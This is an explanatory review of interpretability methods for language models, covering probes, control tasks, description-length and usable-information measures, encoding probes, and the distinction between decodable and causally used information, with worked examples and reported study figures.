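# Probes, counterfactuals and other ways of interpreting language models: what each can and cannot show

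## Language models, their representations and three kinds of claim about them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, usually to the next word given the words before it. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers in medicine, neuroscience and political science now use them to analyse texts. What a model does depends on numbers set during training, often billions of them, which nobody can read as rules. Interpretability research tries to find out how a model gets from the text it is given to its answer.

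Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of ten years of work, broadly defines an interpretability method as any approach that gives insight into a mechanism of a language-processing system, and a mechanism as any process that connects one state of the system with another. This definition covers both a count of how often a model errs on questions about women and an experiment that overwrites the contents of a single layer, although the two support very different conclusions.

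### From tokens to a prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The network then passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. In the usual design, the transformer, the new vector for a token can also depend on the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" may get a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation.

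Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the process as a recursion. The activations begin as the input, $a^{(0)} = x$, and each layer $l$ from 1 to $L$ computes

$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$$

where $f^{(l)}$ is the function that training has fixed for that layer. The last layer gives the output, $y = a^{(L)}$. In a language model the output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the software converts into probabilities. To write a longer text it picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

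A layer in this scheme gets information about the text only through the activations below it, so anything in the text that affects the output must leave some trace in every layer on the way. But not everything in the activations affects the output, since they can carry plenty of information that later layers don't use.

A model's representation of a text is its activations for that text, viewed as information about the text. Researchers mostly want to know what a representation contains about concepts, which are properties of a text that people can name, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, whether a review is favourable, or whether a candidate has served in the military. Researchers choose these concepts and don't give the model a list of them, so the model may group texts by quite different properties.

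An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. If a model that screens loan applications rejects someone because of their postcode, an explanation that cites low income may be plausible, but it is not faithful. Calderon and Reichart consider such explanations dangerous and argue that faithfulness requires causal evidence. Correlations are enough for some purposes, such as finding hypotheses to test later in a controlled experiment.

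### Three claims about one sentence

Take the sentence "The candidate, a former Marine, promised to cut property taxes", and a model that reads it and rates the candidate's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. The concept is military background. A researcher might claim any of the following:

- **The concept is decodable from the activations.** A probe, which is a separate and usually simple predictor, learns from the activations for many such sentences to tell veterans from other candidates, and does so better than a stated baseline. The rating plays no part in this.
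- **The model uses the concept.** The researcher leaves the sentence alone, alters the information about military background inside the network, and the rating moves.
- **Changing the concept in the text changes the output.** The researcher writes "teacher" in place of "Marine", and the rating moves. Nobody has to open the model for this.

None of the three claims guarantees the others. The probe may detect the word "Marine" whether or not the rating depends on it. If replacing "Marine" with "teacher" changes the rating, something in the activations must have carried the effect, but it need not have been information about military background, because the swap also changes what a reader would guess about the candidate's politics, education and sex.

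*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simple example in which the first claim holds without the second. It studies models that process sequences of balanced brackets, where a researcher can compute the correct nesting depth exactly. Probes could recover depth and distance even on sequences unlike those in training, but deleting the parts of the activations that the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behavior.

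*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested all three claims on one concept. People tend to gamble more after a loss that is still open and less after one they have settled, and the study tested whether language models show the same "realization effect". It began with the text the models produced. Several models read scenarios in 11 versions and named a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs, giving about 54,000 responses. The wording changed the wagers, but not in the human pattern, since wagers rose after settled losses.

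To test decodability, they used Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They averaged its layer 18 activations separately over the settled and open scenarios in 756 matched pairs, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. This direction also separated settled from open scenarios in prompts that were not used to build it, though less sharply when the model was asked for a wager. They then added the direction to the activations while the model answered 648 prompts. The mean wager rose by roughly 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open", and the median did not change.

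Walsh and Barkett conclude that successful decoding is insufficient evidence of use, and their data bear that out. The data do not show that Gemma ignores the concept. When the authors asked the model outright whether a scenario was settled or open, a strong push along a closely related direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to about 20 percent. A direction that barely changes how the model names the concept is a poor tool for finding out whether the model uses it. The unsteered model also got this direct question right only 52 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, although its activations separated the two kinds of scenario well. (Some of those prompts contained the instruction twice, so the authors treat this part as a diagnostic check.)

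### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Many interpretability researchers now describe such distinctions in vocabulary from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels.

Association, the lowest of the three, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Pearl writes it as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that we see $x$. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, as in "Will my headache go if I take aspirin?" Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid do(x), z)$, where $do(x)$ means that somebody set $x$ to its value and $z$ is anything observed afterwards. A counterfactual concerns how a past case would have gone if something had been different, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"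 Pearl writes this as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have occurred under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred.

Information from a lower level cannot settle a question at a higher one. A shop cannot learn from its sales records what doubling the price would do, because customers will react to the new price. A controlled trial measures a drug's average effect, but not what would have happened to a particular treated patient without the drug, because nobody can go back and leave that patient untreated.

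The claim that a concept can be decoded from a model's activations is about an association, while the claim that the model uses the concept is about the effect of intervening on those activations. The claim about the text can be about either an intervention or a counterfactual. If a researcher swaps "Marine" for "teacher" in a thousand sentences and reports the average change in rating, that is an intervention on the input. Whether a particular candidate would have scored higher as a teacher is a counterfactual question. Researchers usually call the edited sentence a counterfactual text, which obscures this difference.

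Pearl's obstacle looks smaller for a language model than for a patient, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network twice, once with a change and once without. But Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when such a rerun answers a true counterfactual. That depends on which other variables stay fixed, and because every layer feeds the next, holding "everything else" fixed is not well defined until the researcher specifies what it includes.

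Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode a confounder, some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect on the prompts tested. The researcher still cannot call it *the* refusal mechanism or expect the effect to hold against new kinds of attack. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to begin every study by naming the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, because "how well can a probe recover refusal?" and "how much does refusal change under this edit?" ask for different quantities, even when both are estimated from the same activations.

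In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 papers. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. To get this figure, they sorted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" by the level of claim each suggests, and they concede that some of these verbs may be mere convention. Loose wording is easy to find. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of a model with that from another, lets researchers make "definitive causal claims". According to Joshi and colleagues, it shows that one edit is enough to shift the output on average over the tested prompts. Editing other parts of the network might have the same effect, and the edited part might not be necessary.

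### Seven families of method

Calderon and Reichart sort the literature into seven families, drawing on the divisions in earlier surveys. They describe each family by properties such as the mechanism it explains and whether it needs access to the model's internals.

| Family | What it takes as input | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One text and the model's prediction for it | How much each word contributed to that prediction |
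| Probing and clustering | Activations for many texts | What information the representations hold |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Neurons, layers and the connections between them | What an internal component does |
| Diagnostic sets | Texts chosen to test one ability or bias | How well the model performs on such cases |
| Counterfactuals and adversarial attacks | A text and an altered version of it | Which change, or which concept, alters the output |
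| Natural language explanations | A text, with the model's own account of its answer | Why the model gave that answer, in words |
| Self-explaining models | A text, fed to a model whose steps people can follow | The model's own decision, through those steps |

Methods in the same family can support different kinds of claim. Mechanistic interpretability includes activation patching, which is an intervention, and methods that only record which texts make a neuron respond. Counterfactual methods include some that edit the text and others that edit the activations.

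### Who uses which methods

To see how the families of method are used in practice, Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers from the database Semantic Scholar. They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro label each paper three times from its title and abstract, and kept the majority label. Gemini classified 2,009 papers as relevant, 1,495 of them in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, and 514 in other fields. One of the two researchers then labelled 100 papers by hand. Of those that Gemini had accepted, 96 percent were relevant, and Gemini's label for the family of method matched the researcher's in 92 percent of cases.

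Feature attribution is the most common approach both in NLP, with about a third of the papers, and outside it, with 39 percent. Methods that look inside the network are much less common outside NLP. Mechanistic work makes up 11.2 percent of the NLP papers but only 1.8 percent (nine papers) of the rest. Only four papers outside NLP used counterfactual methods in the whole decade. Researchers outside NLP prefer clustering and two off-the-shelf tools, LIME and SHAP, which fit a simple, readable model around a single prediction. Calderon and Reichart attribute this partly to convenient software. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME.

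Neuroscience is the main exception. Probing accounts for 64 percent of its papers, compared with 11.2 percent in NLP. Causal methods appear in 5.2 percent of NLP papers and 1.9 percent of papers outside NLP, but in none of the neuroscience papers. The neuroscience sample is small, with at most about 50 papers, because all the fields outside NLP together supplied only 32 probing papers. If neuroscientists used causal methods as often as NLP researchers do, a sample of 50 would still contain no papers that use them about 7 percent of the time.

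The newest trend is written explanations, in which the model gives its own reasons. Outside NLP, these explanations appear in 48.7 percent of the 2023 and 2024 papers that use large language models and in 6.2 percent of the others. A researcher can get one by asking the model for it. Calderon and Reichart are worried by the rapid adoption because it is still disputed whether these explanations are faithful.

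Several of the numbers depend partly on the labelling rules. Gemini saw only titles and abstracts, and a paper counted as causal only if its abstract mentioned causality. The instructions defined probing to include "aligning model representations with signals (like brain activity)", so the 64 percent includes studies that predict brain recordings without training a probe on a concept. Political science had no label of its own and was counted under social science. When Gemini could not tell whether a probing paper explained single cases or general patterns, the paper was labelled as explaining general patterns, which contributes to the finding that 75 percent of neuroscience papers seek general explanations. Coverage ends in mid-2024.

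Counts like these also depend heavily on the search. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes an attempt to count mechanistic interpretability papers. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone returned work unrelated to neural networks, but adding "neural networks" to the query excluded relevant papers. The Web of Science database returned only 24 papers.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, provide a newer count. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences, and checked 25 of the answers by hand, with 88 percent agreement. Concept-based explanations were the most common category at 31 percent, followed by mechanistic interpretability at 19 percent and feature attribution at 18 percent. In 108 papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the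 share for mechanistic interpretability was higher, at 26.8 percent, and the share for feature attribution was lower, at 8.9 percent. That suggests NLP research has turned towards model internals since Calderon and Reichart's count, although the categories differ and a paper could fall into more than one. Moshkovitz and colleagues also found that 56 percent of the 617 papers claimed to test faithfulness, while 11 percent formally defined what they were trying to explain. They did not count papers in neuroscience or the social sciences.

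## What a probe measures

Training a probe is routine, and most of the debate in the field is about how to interpret its score, because a probe can reach 97 percent accuracy for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

### Training a probe

To probe for part of speech, a researcher needs text in which people have labelled each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences labelled with 45 tags for categories such as noun, plural noun and verb. They ran 39,832 of the sentences through ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer, and recorded each word's activation at one layer. Without changing ELMo, they trained a probe to predict a word's tag from that activation alone, then scored the probe on sentences held back from training.

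The simplest probe is linear:

$$P(y_i = k \mid a_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(W a_i + b)_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of word $i$, and $y_i$ is its tag. The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per tag, and $b$ has one offset per tag. Each tag's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus the tag's offset. The softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. An ELMo layer gives 1,024 numbers per word, so this probe has 45 × 1,024 + 45 = 46,125 numbers to learn. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the activation and the tag. With two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it has about two million numbers to learn.

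Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the popularity of probing to papers published between 2015 and 2018 that tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be read from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio used linear probes on the intermediate layers of neural networks. Adi and colleagues, then Conneau and colleagues, probed vectors representing whole sentences. These researchers disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. According to Hewitt and Liang, Alain and Bengio wanted simple probes in order to find easily accessible information, while Conneau and colleagues thought a useful property might be encoded in a form a linear probe would miss.

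### A probe for sentence trees

A part-of-speech tag describes a single word, but syntax also includes the relations between words. Linguists often draw these relations as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether a model's activations contain whole dependency trees.

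The structural probe method represents a sentence's syntax tree as distances between words. The distance between two words is the number of branches on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" is right beside "was", but *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, puts them four branches apart in the tree. "Chef" is one branch from "was", because the chef, not the store, was out of food. Anyone who knows all the distances can redraw the tree by joining the words that are one branch apart.

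Activations also have distances between them, but those reflect everything the model encodes, and syntax is only a part of that. The structural probe therefore looks for a linear transformation, a matrix $B$, after which the squared distance between two activations matches the distance between the two words in the tree:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(a_i - a_j) \rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

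The outer sum runs over the sentences $s$ of a corpus in which people have drawn the trees, $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence, and $d_T(i,j)$ is the distance between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. To get a tree for a new sentence, the researcher computes all the transformed distances and connects all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. A second probe of the same kind predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed activation. These depths give the direction of each link, because the deeper word depends on the other.

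Hewitt and Manning found such transformations for ELMo and for BERT, another model from 2018, but not for simple baselines such as word vectors computed without context. The method is still in use. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains one structural probe per layer, with a $B$ that reduces each activation to 64 numbers. According to the blog post, the method tests whether a model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned syntax.

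### Clustering

Clustering does without labels. In one common version, k-means, the researcher picks a number of groups, and the software sorts the activations so that each lies as near as possible to the centre of its group:

$$\min_{c,\,\mu} \sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

where $c(i)$ is the group of activation $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is that group's centre. The researcher then reads the texts in each group and decides what they have in common.

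Clustering activations can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label, and because it uses no labels, it can't learn the task from them as a probe might. But people still choose the number of groups and name them afterward. Clustering can also miss a concept that the activations encode, because the groups depend on whatever produces the largest distances between activations. For example, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) compared structural probes with the raw distances between activations and found that the probes identified syntactic links far more accurately.

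### What a high score can come from

A part-of-speech probe can score well by learning each word's most common tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". If the activation identifies the word and "walk" is usually a verb in the probe's training data, the probe can predict "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

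Untrained networks make good baselines for this reason. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe on the first layer of this network tagged 95.7 percent of words correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for the fully trained ELMo. The probe was therefore nearly as accurate when the layers above the word vectors had learned nothing about English.

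Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe could score well by learning the task itself. If a representation preserves everything about the text, a powerful enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from it. A high score on part-of-speech tagging could mean that the model has organised its activations by part of speech, or that the probe learned to identify parts of speech during training.

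### Random labels as a control

To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang train the same probe a second time on labels that have no linguistic meaning. For every word in the vocabulary they draw a tag at random, roughly as often as the tag occurs in the real data, and they give each occurrence of the word that tag. "Love" might count as an adverb in every sentence. They call this a control task. No model could have picked up the random tags from its training text, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

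$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

The linear probe on ELMo's first layer scores 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scores 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so most of the extra capacity went into memorizing.

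| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags, which suggests that the large probes then in common use were much bigger than the task required. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real data and 93.0 percent on an arbitrary rule, a selectivity of −0.7.

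Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which may explain its higher accuracy.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) dispute this design in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that a lookup table can solve the control task almost perfectly by returning the stored tag for any word in the training data and the most common tag for any new word. If 3 percent of the test words were new and the most common tag were wrong for 85 percent of them, the table would score about 97.5 percent (1 − 0.03 × 0.85). Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad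 at memorizing, and Pimentel and colleagues ask why that is desirable when so much of knowing a language is memorized vocabulary.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its method prompts the language model for the tags, without a separate classifier, and another test in the paper showed that this method was the least prone to learning the task by itself. Yet it scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The paper attributes this to the assumption that representations cannot help with random tags, which gives the probe all the credit for learning them. In fact, a representation that clearly identifies each word makes random tags easier to learn.

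Controls are still useful despite these objections if they are designed around a shortcut the probe could actually use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control with two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes take an activation from a model's written-out reasoning and predict whether activation patching with it will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes at the reported layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position cannot explain the whole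 result.

### Counting the cost in bits

Voita and Titov dropped accuracy as the measure and asked how much work it takes to get from the activations to the labels. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p(y_i \mid a_i)$ to the right label, the message costs

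$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid a_i)$$

Sending a label takes about 0.014 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.99, one bit if the probability was 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it was 0.01. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message also needs bits to convey the probe. The total number of bits is the description length.

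Voita and Titov compute the description length in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and a weight takes fewer bits if its exact value matters less. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe, and she and the receiver train identical probes on those labels. She uses the probe to encode the next portion, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. If the activations are well organised for the task, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples, and the later portions take few bits to send.

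On ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, a probe with two hidden layers got 93.7 percent of the real tags right and 96.3 percent of the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the random tags were better encoded. But the real tags had a shorter description length, at 163 kilobits against 267 under the variational code and 173 against 302 under the online code. On the next layer up, the description length under the variational code was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the test on the lowest layer with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them, but the description length was always shorter for the real tags.

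Description length is also less noisy than accuracy. In one training run, the probe's accuracy was 97.48 percent on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors and 97.31 percent on its second. In another run the order flipped, with 97.38 percent on the first and 97.48 on the second. The description lengths were clearly different, at 85 kilobits for the first layer and 103 for the second. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, however, was higher on the second layer, so which layer "better represents" parts of speech depends on the measure. Selectivity subtracts how easily the probe can memorize words from a layer, whereas the description length of the real tags does not.

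### Can a layer hold more than the text?

All of this assumes that a representation can hold more or less information about a concept, and that a good probe measures how much. Pimentel and colleagues take the assumption literally and arrive at an awkward conclusion. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The information that a representation $R$ holds about a concept $T$ is their mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known.
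2. Processing cannot add information. For a text $S$ and any function $f$, $I(T; f(S)) \le I(T;S)$. This is a theorem, the data-processing inequality.
3. A model's activations are a function of the text, because the same text always gives the same activations. A representation therefore never holds more about a concept than the text does.
4. No two different texts give exactly the same activations. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so an exact match is vanishingly unlikely if one ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. In principle, then, somebody could work back from the activations to the text, and so the activations hold no less than the text either.

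BERT's activations for a sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself, and we knew that before training any probe. The argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it applies equally to a network with random weights.

It also turns the usual advice about probes around. A probe $q$ can only underestimate the mutual information, because

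$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average prediction loss. The better the probe, the closer the estimate, so the researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex. The question whether the probe found structure or learned the task disappears, because in terms of mutual information there is no difference.

Pimentel and colleagues tested this with large probes in eleven languages, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context,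 BERT did better in all eleven, but by no more than 12 percent.

Six of the part-of-speech gains were negative, the largest in Turkish at −0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues' theory rules out negative gains, since BERT's activation for a word also identifies the word and so must hold at least as much information as its fastText vector. They attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of recovering a word's identity from BERT's activations with limited training data. So even their strongest probes measured only what a certain kind of predictor could extract from a certain amount of data, not the total information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that the field should develop a rigorous measure of how easily information can be extracted.

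### Information that a limited predictor can use

The theorem and the claim that activations depend only on the text are hard to dispute, and the assumption that no two texts share their activations is mild. The questionable step is the first, which equates what a representation holds with mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows why with the example of an encrypted message. Measured by mutual information, an intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in full, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In practice, nobody without the key can use any of that information. Decrypting the message makes the plans readable without increasing the mutual information.

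Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. They start with the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when it predicts $Y$ from $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which access to $X$ reduces this loss:

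$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor gets no input. The definition also requires that every predictor in the set could have ignored its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a concept is present when they match. Measured by log loss, a linear probe can do no better than always predicting a 50% chance that the concept is present, so the usable information for linear probes is zero bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. A linear probe can now detect the concept without error, so the usable information is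 one bit. The mutual information between the activation and the concept is one bit at both layers. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such a gain does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the extra step creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

Measuring what a chosen set of predictors can extract makes comparisons between layers and between models meaningful. A trained network and a random one may hold the same information about a text, but Voita and Titov's online code needed 192 kilobits to send part-of-speech tags with the first layer of the trained ELMo and 294 with the first layer of the partly random one. However, a statement such as "layer 8 encodes syntax" is incomplete until the researcher specifies which predictors can read it, and the theory gives no rule for choosing them. Researchers usually choose linear probes, partly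 because they reason that later layers could easily use anything so simple to extract, but testing whether those layers do use it requires an intervention.

### Predicting activations from features

Even a carefully chosen probe has two problems. First, scores for different concepts are not comparable. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) probed wav2vec2, a speech model from 2020, and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. This doesn't show that the model relies more on speaker identity than on speech sounds, because the two tasks have different labels and different levels of difficulty. Second, concepts are correlated. Many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe trained to detect grammar may be detecting individual words instead.

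Shen and colleagues' Encoding Probe reverses the usual direction by predicting a model's activations from features that people can name, much as neuroscientists predict brain recordings. It uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. The score is the share of variation in the activations that the features fail to explain, $1 - R^2$. The researchers fit the regression with all the features, then remove one group and fit it again. The rise in unexplained variation measures what that group contributed beyond the others. They applied this method to BERT and several versions of wav2vec2, using text and audio from a collection of audiobooks.

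The two directions gave different results, so information can evidently be easy to extract and still make up a tiny part of a representation. In the top layers of a wav2vec2 model trained further to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still pick out speech sounds with reasonable accuracy. But removing the phonetic features from the Encoding Probe made almost no difference, while removing speaker identity left nearly all the variation unexplained. In a version trained to transcribe speech, speaker identity could be decoded from the top layers but contributed very little to them.

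For syntax, Shen and colleagues used vocabulary (as fastText vectors) and grammatical features such as part of speech and depth in the tree. Vocabulary contributed more than grammar in BERT and in both speech models tested. But removing the grammatical features always made the prediction worse, even with vocabulary still included, and they conclude that these models encode some syntax beyond what vocabulary explains. Two design choices weaken this conclusion. The grammatical features include the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, which are not syntax, and BERT receives word positions as part of its input. A fastText vector is also only a proxy for a word, so some of the contribution attributed to grammar may come from vocabulary information that a linear function of the vector misses.

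The paper lists several limits of its method. The method is observational, so it cannot show what causes what inside the model or what role a feature plays in the model's computations. A linear regression may miss nonlinear relations. A feature the researchers left out may account for some of what they credit to the features they included. One group of features can also explain more than another just because it has more or richer features, so the paper advises caution in ranking the groups.

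### Probes on unfamiliar text

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out sentences from the same collection as its training sentences, where any shortcut that worked in training will work again. A better test uses text in which the shortcut fails. Diego-Simón and colleagues ran such a test on structural probes for BERT-large and two 2023 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained the probes on 11,827 sentences from blogs and other websites, then generated 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time, such as the number of words between a subject and its verb.

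The probes tended to link words that stand close together. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes also did worse on nested clauses. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are neighbours, but the probes found the link less often as the number of nested clauses grew. The same weaknesses appeared in ordinary web text, where the trained probes did no better than raw distances between activations for the most deeply nested links. How predictable the words were made little difference. This is mildly surprising because Maudslay and Cotterell found in 2021, as Diego-Simón and colleagues recount, that syntactic probes did not carry over to sentences made of nonsense words.

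The bracket-sequence study and Walsh and Barkett's work on Gemma 3 4B had better results on new data. However, the bracket models process only an artificial language, and Gemma's new prompts still described gambling. None of this work involves a model near the size of those in commercial use in 2026, so it leaves largely untested whether probes on the largest models still work when the text changes.

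A probe may fail on new text because it learned a shortcut, or because the model encodes unusual sentences differently or not at all. One way to find out is to try another probe on the same activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues did this with the Polar Probe, which predicts the type and direction of each link as well as its existence. Its accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's as the distance between subject and verb grew. Some of the syntax that the structural probe missed was therefore in the activations.

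## From decodable information to used information

Researchers often move from a probe's score to a claim about how the model works. The inference usually has this form:

1. The concept is decodable from the model's activations.
2. The concept is relevant to the task the model performs.
3. Therefore, the model uses the concept to perform the task.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Consider a toy model that judges whether film reviews are favourable. One of its layers gives each review an activation of two numbers. The first, $a_1$, is positive if the wording praises the film and negative if it criticises it. The second, $a_2$, is positive if the reviewer recommends the film and negative if not. The output is

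$$y = 2a_1 + 0 \cdot a_2$$

and the model calls the review favourable when $y$ is positive. Recommendations are clearly relevant to whether a review is favourable, and a probe that looks at the sign of $a_2$ detects them without error. But the output weight on $a_2$ is zero, so a researcher could overwrite $a_2$ with any number and every verdict would stay the same.

A correlation between the concept and the output doesn't show that the model uses the concept. If 90 percent of reviewers recommend the films they praise and advise against the films they criticise, the recommendation will match the model's verdict nine times out of ten, even though the model ignores the recommendation.

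### Encoding without need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the inference by training models on a task in which a chosen concept could not help. The task was natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on the same number of pairs from the full collection. They then probed all the models for tense using separate sentences.

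The probes detected tense about equally well whether or not training had held it constant. For one recurrent network, accuracy was 82.8 percent with tense held constant and 82.9 percent without. Guessing would give 50 percent. The results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started that network from random vectors and trained it on the full collection, tense accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Even with random starting vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8 percent) or not (63.1 percent).

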